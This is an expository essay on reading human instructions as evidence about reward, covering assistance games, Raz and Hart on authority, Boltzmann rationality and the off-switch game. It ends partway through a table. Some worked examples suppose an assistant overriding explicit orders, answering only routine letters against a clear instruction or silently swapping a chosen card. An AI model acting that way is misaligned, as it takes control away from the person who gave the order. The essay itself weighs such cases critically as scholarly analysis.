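# Human Instructions as Evidence About Reward Rather Than as Commands

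## Why an assistant has to interpret what it is told

Instructions to AI assistants nearly always leave something out. An assistant can follow the words literally, or it can treat them as evidence about what the speaker wants and act on its best estimate. The second approach is supported by formal theory that draws on probability, game theory and the study of how people use language.

A woman tells her assistant, "From now on, you deal with my correspondence." She might want it to sort the post, put the urgent letters on top and leave the writing to her. She might want it to answer routine letters, such as those from the dentist or about invoices, and pass on the rest. Or she might want it to handle everything, including which old friends to keep in touch with, in which case it would take over decisions she has so far made herself.

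Some misreadings would harm her much more than others. If she wanted the routine letters answered and the assistant only sorts them, she loses an evening and has to repeat herself. If she wanted sorting and it answers the dentist, she may have an appointment she can't keep. If it starts deciding about her friendships when she didn't want it to, a friend of thirty years gets a form letter or no reply, and she might not find out for months. The opposite mistake is mild. If she wanted the assistant to deal with all her letters and it keeps bringing them to her, she can correct it with one more sentence.

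### Updating on a sentence

The woman is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the assistant acts. The *assistant* is the AI system or robot that receives the instruction. Her *reward function* scores outcomes by how much she wants them. She knows this function at least roughly, but the assistant has only a *belief* about it, meaning a probability for each reward function she might have.

Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a belief on new evidence. Write θ for a candidate reward function and u for her sentence. Then

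P(θ | u) = P(u | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(u | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates θ′. In words: multiply how probable each candidate was beforehand by how probable she would be to choose this sentence if that candidate were true, then rescale so that the results add up to one. With some illustrative numbers:

| What she wants | Probability before | Chance she would use these words | Probability after |
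| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Routine letters answered | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Everything decided for her | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Before she spoke, sorting was what she most likely wanted. Now it is the least likely, because she would probably have said "sort" if she had wanted that. The probability of the broadest meaning rises from 10% to 26%.

To choose an action, the assistant needs to know her rewards as well as the probabilities. Suppose that answering only the routine letters gives her a reward of 4, 10 and 5 in the three cases, and that running the whole correspondence gives her −40, −30 and 10. Under the new probabilities, the expected reward is about 7.4 for answering the routine letters and about −21.7 for running everything. Acting on the broadest meaning would therefore still be a bad idea, even though her words made that meaning more than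 twice as probable.

Most of the difficulty is in filling in the third column of the table, because the assistant needs a model of how this woman chooses her words. If that model is wrong, the same arithmetic gives wrong answers.

### From typing errors to coffee

Programmers met a small version of this problem more than half a century ago. Warren Teitelman, who worked on the programming language Lisp at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, built a facility called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". In *History of Interlisp* (2008), he traced it to his annoyance at a Fortran compiler that could identify a misspelled keyword and its line but still would not compile the program. Later, a teletype with sticking keys kept doubling his letters. He thought any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing without knowing what the program was for. He dated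 DWIM to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968.

When a program hit an undefined name, DWIM searched a list of names that fitted the context and measured how far each one was from what the user had typed. If the nearest differed only by, say, a doubled letter, DWIM made the correction, printed a notice and carried on. Otherwise it offered the nearest match and waited for approval. If the user had left the terminal, it eventually defaulted to yes or no, depending on how close the match was. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter describes two settings: CAUTIOUS asks before most corrections, and TRUSTING makes most of them without asking. The chapter argues that wrong guesses are harmless because the error has already stopped the program and the user can undo the correction, unless the correction sets off something destructive before the user can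 interrupt. It reports that no such case had yet been seen.

DWIM already contained much of the later theory in simple form. Its rules were to act when the guess was safe, ask when it wasn't, and take care with actions that couldn't be undone. But it had no estimate of what the user wanted, and it ran only when an instruction failed. "You deal with my correspondence" contains no error, so such a system would find nothing to correct.

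Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a request for coffee to explain why instructions need interpretation in an interview with the Future of Life Institute about his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He said that a person who asks someone to fetch coffee means "on the whole, I'd rather have coffee than not". She isn't making coffee the other person's mission in life, and she doesn't want them to kill for it, empty her bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert. Russell sees the request as a small, local sign of a much larger structure of preferences, which the machine knows only in part. He contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give the machine an objective and it pursues that objective as if nothing else mattered.

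Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, so adding exceptions about killing, the bank account and the desert to the coffee objective is unlikely to fix the standard model. He proposes replacing that model with three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

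The uncertainty in the second principle makes a difference only when more evidence may arrive. Russell grants that if nothing can resolve the uncertainty, a machine can average the possible objectives, weighted by probability, and pursue that average as a single definite objective. The calculation about the letters used such an average. But when more evidence may arrive, the machine can gain by waiting, watching or asking, and a machine with one fixed average objective has no reason to do any of these.

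### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalized this idea. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that observe someone's actions and infer which reward function would make them optimal. It identifies two flaws in using these methods directly. The first is that the robot could adopt the person's reward as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should want her to have coffee, not want coffee itself. This flaw is easy to fix. The second is that the methods assume she acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But someone who wants a robot to learn how to make coffee will also explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

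Their remedy was a game for two cooperating players, which most researchers now call an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, and the principal's reward function determines it. Only the principal knows that function. The assistant starts with a prior belief and learns from what she does, including what she tells it. Formally the game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

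with these parts:

- S is the set of states of the world, for instance which letters lie unanswered.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. Giving an instruction can be one of hers.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state s′, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, stays the same for the whole game, and only the human observes it.
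- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, the same number for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the distribution that supplies the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, collect the reward and see what the other did. The optimal pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ). In the 2016 version, the two act at the same time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees the human's action before it picks its own, which is closer to how an instruction works.

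In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Her reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. She goes first and can make two items in any mix. Then the robot, which starts with all values of θ equally probable, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.53, she slightly prefers paperclips and, acting alone, would make two of them, for a reward of 1.06. A robot that takes this as plain efficient behaviour concludes that θ is above one half, 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 47.7 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gets only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.06 on her own move and gains 2.3 on the robot's. Because the robot shares her reward, she has a reason to teach it without being told to, and an assistant that knows this can infer more from her actions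 than from those of someone acting alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The assistant can therefore compress every letter and remark so far into one set of probabilities, like the last column of the table above, without losing anything that matters. But the proof applies to players who can agree on their policies before the human learns θ. A woman and her new assistant have made no such agreement, so the assistant has to guess what her way of speaking conveys.

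Economists have long studied a related problem, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, and whatever goes wrong between the robot and the human comes from what the robot does not know.

Fern and colleagues developed an earlier version of the idea, in which a machine helps a person whose goal is hidden from it. They treated the person as part of the environment, so she had no incentive to teach the machine. For years, researchers solved only very small examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier games as having around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, and tackles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

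### What the reward function stands for

This mathematics does not determine what R should measure. "What she wants" can mean several things, which Gabriel (2020) distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

An assistant aligned with her *instructions* does what she tells it to do. King Midas had this problem when everything he touched turned to gold, just as he had asked. In the letters example, such an assistant would deal with all correspondence, including junk mail and love letters. An assistant aligned with her *expressed intentions* does what she means, which may require it to know a great deal about language, customs and institutions. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between instructions and intentions. But intentions can still be misinformed or harmful, and a fast system will encounter situations she never formed any intentions about.

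The assistant could instead go by her *revealed preferences*, the preferences her behaviour shows. Suppose she has left her cousin's letters unopened for two years. She may dislike the cousin, or she may be ashamed of how late her reply is. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and behaviour gives little guidance on rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel's deeper objection is that people choose things that hurt them, and that those who have had little learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes up his list and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

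*Informed preferences* are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, for example that the cousin is ill. To find them, the assistant has to correct what it observes. Even a rational, well-informed person can also want something terrible. *Interests* are what is objectively good for her. An assistant serving them might keep up a friendship she has decided to end, because friends are good for people. Gabriel's sixth and last target is *values*, which requires the assistant to do what it morally ought to do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice.

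Gabriel classifies the 2016 paper under revealed preferences, which seems only partly right. Her instruction is behaviour, but in an assistance game she may have chosen it in order to be understood, so her intentions matter too. The definition does exclude a principal who is mistaken about her own reward, because she observes θ directly. The basic game can therefore represent an instruction that fails to capture what she wants, but not a case where the cousin's illness would change her mind about what matters to her, or where her interests differ from anything she wants.

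The basic game also assumes that the person's preferences don't change, an assumption researchers have relaxed in several ways. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who learns what she likes only by trying things, while the robot sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them. They found that a person who does better alone is not always the one a robot can help most. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, and proves that without this condition there are basic limits to what an assistant can learn. Russell lists as an open problem how to ensure that machines gain nothing by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

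The example of the woman with the letters is simplified by assuming that her preferences and skills do not change. She knows roughly what she wants done with her post, she will want the same next year, and she does not get worse at writing to her friends because the assistant has been doing it for her. Real people may differ from her in all three ways. Under these assumptions, the assistant revises its estimate of what she wants only because it has learned something, not because her preferences have changed.

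## Commands, evidence and the difference between them

The calculation about the letters used the woman's sentence as evidence about what she wants. This is the *evidential reading* of an instruction. On the *command reading*, her sentence settles what the assistant should do, whatever else the assistant believes about what she wants. Philosophers of law have studied what it would mean for a sentence to settle something in this way, because law consists largely of some people telling others what to do.

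Jeremy Bentham thought a command was a statement about the speaker's state of mind. He read "Kill the robber" as short for "My will is that you kill the robber", which comes close to the evidential reading. Hart (1997), in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of an essay he published in 1982, argues that Bentham was wrong. Someone who says "Shut the door" implies that she wants the door shut, but she doesn't assert it. The hearer infers her wish from the fact that she spoke, just as he would infer that she wanted him to leave if she pushed him towards the door.

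So Hart's hearer draws inferences too. What makes the sentence a command is what the speaker intends him to do next. Hart starts from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a person commands when he says "do this" and expects the hearer to need no reason beyond the speaker's will. Hart finds two features in this:

- A command is *peremptory*. The speaker intends it to cut off the hearer's own deliberation about whether the act is a good idea. She doesn't offer it as the strongest reason among many, because he could only find it the strongest by weighing the others, and she meant him not to weigh them. Threats are a fallback for a hearer who insists on deliberating.
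- A command is *content-independent*. The same person can order someone to post a letter, close a window and cancel a dinner, which have nothing in common, and intend each order to be a reason for doing the thing ordered. An ordinary reason for closing the window, such as a cold draught, has to do with windows.

Hart allows that people may accept orders in this way only within certain areas of conduct. He also describes a sadistic sergeant-major who gives a clumsy recruit order after order, hoping the recruit will fail and be punished. Someone who knew the sergeant-major and read his orders purely as evidence would conclude that he wanted them disobeyed. Hart doubts that such orders are really commands and thinks they depend on the normal case, in which the speaker wants what she orders.

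### Raz's arbitrator

Joseph Raz, whose work helped Hart to see the importance of Hobbes's remark, tried to explain why anyone should let another person's order replace their own deliberation. His main example, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Suppose the wall between two neighbours' gardens has fallen, and the arbitrator decides that one of them must pay for it. That neighbour now has a new reason to pay. But Raz argues that she shouldn't add it to her old reasons, such as the age of the wall and whose tree fell on it, because the arbitrator's job was to consider those facts for her.

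*Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma, 2007) divides Raz's theory of authority into three claims. The *dependence thesis* is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The *normal justification thesis* is that one person normally has authority over another if the second person would probably comply better with those reasons by following the first's directives than by trying to follow the reasons himself. The *pre-emption thesis* is that a directive replaces the subject's own judgement about the reasons behind it. Raz called the theory the *service conception* because on this view authorities serve the people they direct.

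His argument against counting the same reasons twice runs as follows:

1. The arbitrator should base his decision on the reasons that already apply to the neighbours.
2. If he does this properly, his decision reflects the combined weight of those reasons.
3. A neighbour who weighs the decision beside the same reasons counts them once directly and once through the decision.
4. She should therefore go by the decision or by the underlying reasons, but not by both.
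5. She does better by going by the decision, since otherwise the arbitrator would have no authority over her.
6. The decision therefore replaces the underlying reasons.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth step, because without it she could avoid double counting just as well by ignoring the arbitrator. The decision replaces only the reasons that the arbitrator was supposed to consider, and Raz allows the neighbours to reject it if the arbitrator was drunk, had taken a bribe or lacked important evidence that has since turned up.

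In Raz's theory, authorities serve the people they direct, but here the woman directs an assistant that serves her. The theory can still apply, because the assistant's reasons come from what she wants. Under it, she has authority over the assistant wherever following her orders would get her more of what she wants than acting on the assistant's own estimate would. Formal results on when an assistant should obey depend on the same comparison.

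Raz's worry about double counting is familiar in statistics. Suppose the woman gets a letter from her dentist moving Thursday's appointment, and she tells the assistant to cancel her Thursday lift. If the assistant has read the letter too, it shouldn't treat her order as independent confirmation that the appointment has moved. It can still use both the letter and the order by calculating how likely she was to give that order *given that she had read the letter*, then applying Bayes' rule, which counts everything once. This weakens the fourth step of Raz's argument, because someone with a good enough model of how the arbitrator reached his decision can use the decision and the reasons together.

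### Directives as signs

Donald Regan, a legal scholar who replied to Raz in 1989, thought that a directive only indicates what there is reason to do anyway. He called such directives *indicator rules*. A hiker follows a guide's instruction to keep left of the stream because the guide knows where the bog is. The bog is the reason to keep left, and the instruction doesn't add another. Gur, a legal philosopher, describes this "deflationary" approach as increasingly dominant in discussions of law. Its supporters grant that people often have reasons to do what the law requires, including some that arise because it is the law, such as the risk of a penalty, but they deny that the requirement is itself a reason.

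Heidi Hurd drew a similar conclusion from the difference between practical and theoretical authority. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, define practical authority as authority over action rather than belief. Theoretical authority is the kind a good doctor has about a diagnosis. Hurd argued that practical authority would require a person to act against the balance of reasons as he sees it, which would be irrational, and that law can therefore have only theoretical authority. An assistant built on Hurd's view would treat the woman as an expert on what she wants and give her orders as much weight as her expertise deserved.

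Raz had already considered a proposal of this kind. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does, but still forms his own opinion each time and gives the authority's opinion extra weight. He then errs as often as the authority in cases where the extra weight changes his mind, and as often as before in the rest. Raz concluded that the person should let the authority's judgement replace his own in every case, assuming he has no other relevant information.

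Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on that assumption. Say the woman picks the better of two options 90% of the time and the assistant, working alone, picks it 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and neither option is better in advance. When they disagree, she is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

The assistant should therefore follow her in every disagreement, and it will be right 90% of the time. If it overruled her in a random half of their disagreements, it would be right only 80% of the time. Here Raz and Regan recommend the same behaviour. But suppose the assistant can recognize one kind of question, such as whether two appointments clash, on which it is right 99% of the time. When they disagree about a clash, the chance that she is right falls to about 8%, and always following her becomes a bad policy.

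Raz could accept some of this. He distinguished clear mistakes from large ones with the example of adding up about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, even if the error is tiny. But a total that is off by thousands may look normal. An authority's decision might therefore not be binding when it is clearly mistaken, but the authority's subjects would still not be entitled to recheck every decision for mistakes.

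A related difficulty is how a subject can know that an authority is any good. *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) discusses a charge by the legal theorist Martin that the normal justification thesis and the pre-emption thesis undermine each other. They do seem to conflict if a subject has to examine the reasons behind each directive to find out whether following it is best, since the directive is supposed to spare him that examination. He can avoid this by judging the authority's record over a range of cases and then not reopening individual ones. An assistant can do the same, provided that the past orders it judges the woman by resemble the orders it will get next.

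### Requests that create reasons

Regan's account fits the guide and the bog well, but it fits "Meet me at six" badly. Before the woman said this, six was no better than half past five, so her sentence made six the right time rather than indicating that it already was.

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch distinguishes three ways in which one person can give another a reason to act. The first is *epistemic*, which means pointing out a reason that already exists. For example, a man is about to tell a colleague what he thinks of him, and a friend mentions what the scene would do to their department. The second is *triggering*. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, but only by triggering their existing reason to save money. Enoch calls the third *robust*, and his example is a request. He asks someone to read his mediocre draft on a topic that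 doesn't interest her, and she now has a reason to read it.

On Enoch's account, a person tries to give a reason robustly when she intends to give the hearer a reason and communicates this intention, intends him to recognize it, and intends the reason to depend on his recognizing it. The attempt succeeds only if the hearer already has some general reason to do as she asks. A dictator's small son might order a visitor about with all these intentions. The visitor should obey, because otherwise the father will brutalize innocent people, but the boy's wishes have no authority over him. Robust reason-giving is therefore a special case of triggering. In Enoch's view, Raz's service conception is best seen as an account of which general reasons of this kind exist.

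Some philosophers reject this reduction and think a request gives its reason directly, though they disagree about how strong the reason is. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* argues that requests create new reasons, but ones that are in some sense discretionary, unlike the reason a command is supposed to create.

The evidential reading can account for reasons that requests create, if the modeller is careful. In an assistance game, the woman's words can change the state of the world. Once she has said "six", she will set out in time for six, and an assistant that arrives at half past will leave her waiting in the rain. Her preferences haven't changed, since she always wanted not to wait. The modeller can also record her requests in the state and let the reward depend on whether the assistant honours them. But if the assistant treats her words only as evidence of an hour she already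 preferred, it will look for a preference that doesn't exist.

### Interpreting and deferring

Discussions of instructions often confuse what the speaker meant with whether the assistant should do it. An assistant can work hard to find out what she meant, using her diary, her habits and her tone of voice, and then do it without asking whether it is wise. DWIM did this on a small scale. It guessed which name the programmer had meant to type, then ran the program however foolish it was. An assistant can also take an instruction literally and then refuse to follow it.

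The calculation about the letters assigned a probability to each thing the woman might *want*, without first establishing what she *meant*. Usually this makes no difference, because people mostly ask for what they want. But suppose she adds "every letter, including the ones from my friends". Her meaning is now plain, and a deferring assistant takes over the whole correspondence. An assistant that treats her words as evidence might still suspect that she is only exhausted, and put the probabilities at 15% for sorting, 25% for routine letters and 60% for everything. With the same rewards as before, taking over everything has an expected reward of −7.5, and answering only the routine letters has an expected reward of 6.1. The assistant would therefore answer only the routine letters, knowing that this isn't what she told it to do.

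Smaller orders show more clearly where interpreting ends and deferring begins.

Suppose a user says "Cancel my Thursday appointment" when she has two that day, one with the dentist and one with the accountant. An assistant must interpret the order before it can obey it, so treating it as a command doesn't yet settle what to do. An assistant that defers to commands and one that treats them as evidence about reward will both look for clues, and both may ask her. They differ only if the second starts to consider which appointment she would be better off without, rather than which one she meant.

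Next she says "Pay the plumber four thousand pounds", but his invoice on the table is for four hundred. An assistant that follows the *literal reading*, the conventional meaning of her words, pays ten times too much. An assistant that pays four hundred departs from her words but still defers to her, because it does what she meant, though it could also check with her in a few seconds. Her mistake is clear in Raz's sense, because the assistant can see it without judging whether the plumber deserved the money. If the invoice were missing, the assistant would have to rely on its own opinion of what plumbing should cost, and correcting her on that basis would no longer be interpretation.

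Then she tells it to decline an invitation to her cousin's wedding. The assistant is confident that she'll regret this, but her instruction is unambiguous. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, consider harder cases, including one in which a household robot refuses a man's request for a beer because he is an alcoholic. They propose that a machine must give its reasons when it refuses, and that the user can then override many refusals, but not when complying would endanger other people. They are less settled about danger to the user himself. In their summary, he can override the machine, but they would not let a blind owner override a robot guide dog that refuses to lead him in front of a car.

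On the evidential reading, the woman's insistence is more evidence. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 that she would rather go to the wedding, and she is five times as likely to give this order if she wants to stay away. Her order shifts the odds to 5 to 4 in favour of declining. If she hears the assistant's objection and insists, and this is again five times as likely if she wants to stay away, the odds become 25 to 4, a probability of about 86%. The second factor of five is legitimate only if her insistence reflects fresh thought. If she is repeating herself in the same temper, the assistant has counted one reason twice, which is the mistake that worried Raz. A deferring assistant could also raise the objection, but once she insisted it would decline the invitation without calculating anything.

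Finally, she is choosing a birthday card for her uncle and says "Send the one with the heron". The assistant has studied her taste and her uncle's, and predicts with 95% confidence that both would prefer the fox. It may well be right, but she wanted to pick the card herself, and if the fox arrives she hasn't. Regan's account has trouble with this case, because when she asked for the heron she wasn't indicating that it was the better card. Hass makes a similar point about traffic: a rule about red lights requires drivers to stop without indicating that stopping would be good. The evidential reading can handle the card case only if some of the possible reward functions give weight to *her having chosen*. If the designers have left these out, the assistant can't learn that she wanted to choose, however many cards she picks.

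### What can be said for simply obeying

People often have to make other plans around the orders they give. If the assistant will certainly cancel the dentist appointment when told to, the woman can arrange to be in another city. If it will cancel only when it estimates that she wants it to, she has to predict that estimate, which depends on everything it has ever noticed about her. A defender of the evidential reading can reply that she wants predictability too, so the assistant will give it weight. Literal obedience can also surprise people, as the plumber's four thousand pounds would. The reply is partly right, but she can't rely on an assistant that recalculates the value of predictability before each act. It would do better to adopt a policy of following certain kinds of order without recalculating. Hart observed that people accept orders as peremptory for many reasons, and a favourable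 estimate of the consequences could be one. Evidence would then support the policy, which would settle individual cases.

Accountability is harder to establish when an assistant treats instructions as evidence. If it does what it was told and the result is bad, everyone can see who decided, but if it does something else because that was 83% likely to be what the user wanted, nobody clearly decided. The law of agency has long had to sort out such cases for human agents who exceed their instructions. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that authoritative directives pre-empt the subject's own reasons, but traces this to the subject's accountability for complying. He argues that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority, because a person isn't put in charge by the fact that someone else would do better by treating them as in charge.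 An assistant that treats instructions as evidence can record its estimates and tell the user whenever it departs from an order. Slavkovik and colleagues would go further and require a user who overrides a refusal to show that he has the authority and consent to take on the liability. That arrangement needs a point at which the user's word settles the matter, so it partly relies on the command reading.

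The objection about standing doesn't depend on results. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, points out that a householder can order a guest not to enter a certain room without knowing more than the guest about what is good for either of them. Owens doubts that an appeal to an authority's greater wisdom fully removes the sting of being commanded. Such an appeal would hardly console a woman whose order the assistant had ignored, because the letters are hers and she gets to decide about them.

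The designers can put her wish to decide into the reward function, but she may have the right to decide even on a day when she has no strong wish to. Enoch describes a person who reads a colleague's draft only because the head of department overheard the request and would be annoyed by a refusal. The person reads the draft, but the request hasn't worked as the colleague intended. An assistant that follows the woman's orders only because ignoring them would upset her is in much the same position. It behaves like an assistant that follows them because she gave them, until it becomes confident that she would prefer the fox and would never find out that it had switched the cards.

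## Reward-rational implicit choice

To treat the woman's words as evidence, the assistant needs to know how likely she would be to use them for each thing she might want. The probabilities in the letters example were only illustrative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a formula for calculating them.

The formula applies to more than language. The woman also reveals what she wants when she pushes a robot's arm aside or switches the robot off. Even the row of shoes by her front door is informative, because someone lined them up. Jeon and colleagues treat all of this behaviour as choosing from a set of options, and assume that people tend to pick the options that lead to more reward. They call the choice *implicit* because the person often never sees a list of the options.

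### From a choice to a belief

To use the formula, a designer first has to decide which options the person was choosing from. These options make up the *choice set*, C. If the person watches two recordings of a robot and says which she prefers, C contains the two recordings. If she demonstrates a task by steering the robot, C contains every path she could have steered it along. Nobody has to list those paths for her, but the designer has to guess what they were and may guess wrong.

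The reward functions here score *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that a robot goes through. A sentence isn't a trajectory, so the designer then has to link each option to what the robot does. The *grounding*, ψ, does this by assigning each option a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The value of an option is the expected reward under its grounding.

Write r for a candidate reward function and r̄(c) for the expected reward, under r, of whatever option c grounds to. The probability that she picks c is

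P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r̄(c)) / Σ exp(β · r̄(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the *Boltzmann rule*, which psychologists and economists also use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making in work that trains AI systems on people's preferences. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more often.

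The assistant then puts this probability into Bayes' rule, as it did with the letters, and gets a new probability for each candidate reward function.

A value of β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that choices reveal only the product of the two, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With β = 1, a gap of 1 in reward makes the better option 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. In the letters example, a woman who wanted only sorting would lose 44 points if the assistant ran everything rather than answering the routine letters. With β = 1, the odds that she would avoid that mistake are about 10¹⁹ to 1, which is implausible for a tired person. With β = 0.05, they are about 9 to 1.

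### Where the exponential comes from

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Suppose that her choices earn, on average, ε less than the best option would.
2. Many probability distributions over the options have this average. Choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), because it builds in the least information beyond the average itself.
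3. To maximize the entropy while holding the average fixed, add a multiplier β for the average and a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives −log p(c) − 1 + β · r̄(c) + λ = 0.
4. Therefore p(c) is proportional to exp(β · r̄(c)).

A smaller ε gives a larger β. If she never loses anything, β is infinite, and if she loses as much as someone picking at random, β is 0.

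Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's satisficer accepts an option once it passes a threshold, and she may not care by how much. The derivation replaces her threshold with an average, and a Boltzmann chooser is always more likely to choose the better of two acceptable options.

Pitis collects several other derivations of the same formula. The psychologist Duncan Luce assumed in 1959 that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If those odds are some increasing function f of the gap in reward, then with three options f must satisfy f(x) · f(y) = f(x + y), and only an exponential does. Ortega and Braun derived the formula by accounting for the resources needed to process information. Pitis uses such assumptions to say how an artificial agent *should* choose, so his proof doesn't show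 that people choose this way.

Luce's argument for the exponential works only with at least three options, as Pitis points out. With two, any increasing function of the difference in reward is possible. The entropy argument doesn't justify the exponential either, because with two options the average reward alone determines both probabilities. The exponential is therefore only a convention for an off switch, which the person either presses or doesn't.

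Luce's assumption also causes trouble when options are near-copies of each other. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives those ten a combined probability of 91%. The same happens with instructions if the designer lists ten ways to say "sort the post" and one way to say "deal with my correspondence". The rule then makes a woman who wants sorting very unlikely to say the latter, merely because so many other wordings on the list suit her. If she did say it, the assistant would rule out sorting too quickly. One remedy is to group similar options, as the economist Daniel McFadden did in his nested logit model.

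When β is very large, the calculation becomes simpler. The person practically always picks a best option, so her choice rules out every reward function under which something else in C would have been better. What remains is a constraint:

r̄(c) ≥ r̄(c′) for every c′ in C.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that the probability of every reward function that breaks the constraint goes to zero. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, rely on this limit. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on lava, so each constraint becomes a linear inequality that rules out some of the possible weights. Relying on the limit is risky with real people, because one mistake gives the true reward function probability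 zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

### Pressing the off switch

Suppose a household robot has two bundles of the woman's old letters left to shred, and she presses its off button. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) treated such a press as a decision about a single action, and Jeon and colleagues extended the analysis to longer tasks. The choice set is {press, do nothing}. Doing nothing grounds to the robot finishing the job. Pressing grounds to what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time.

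With invented numbers, let stopping be worth 0. Finishing is worth −2 if she wants to keep the letters and +1 if she wants to be rid of them. The robot thinks these equally likely and takes β to be 1. Then

- P(press | she wants the letters) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88
- P(press | she wants to be rid of them) = 1 / (1 + e¹) ≈ 0.27

and the probability that she wants the letters rises from 0.50 to

(0.88 × 0.50) / (0.88 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.50) ≈ 0.77.

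The expected reward of finishing falls from −0.5 to about −1.3. (On these odds the robot had no business shredding in the first place, but the update works the same way.)

If she had watched and left the button alone, that would have been a choice too, and the probability that she wanted the letters would have fallen to 0.14. This inference would not hold if she had been in another room.

The result depends a lot on β. With β = 3 a press raises the probability to 0.95, and with β = 0.2 only to 0.57. The satisficing argument also ties β to a particular average loss. With β = 1 her average loss is 0.24 if she wants the letters and 0.27 if she doesn't, so a robot that uses one β for both cases assumes slightly more than the argument justifies.

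The robot's inference also depends on the choice set. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the robot's whole plan and picks when it should stop. Suppose shredding each bundle is worth −1 if she wants the letters and +0.5 if she doesn't, and she lets the first bundle go into the shredder before she presses. A robot that considers only whether she pressed at that moment raises the probability that she wants the letters to 0.66. A robot that uses Ghosal and colleagues' assumption lowers it to 0.44, because if she wanted the letters, she would most likely have stopped the robot before the first bundle.

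Larian and colleagues prove that even a clear off signal constrains only the weights of features that occur in the trajectory she interrupted. The robot may learn about old letters from the press, but not about the photographs in the next drawer, which a comparison could include. In one of their simulations, though, the robot learned more from stop signals than from randomly chosen comparisons. The stops came just before the robot entered lava, which mattered most in that environment, and the random pairs seldom differed in how much lava they crossed.

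### Choosing between sentences

The same scheme covers other signals once the designer has specified a choice set and a grounding for each.

| Signal | Choice set | What an option grounds to | What a choice shows if β is very large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself | The other trajectory is no better |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push | No other push would have led to a better path |
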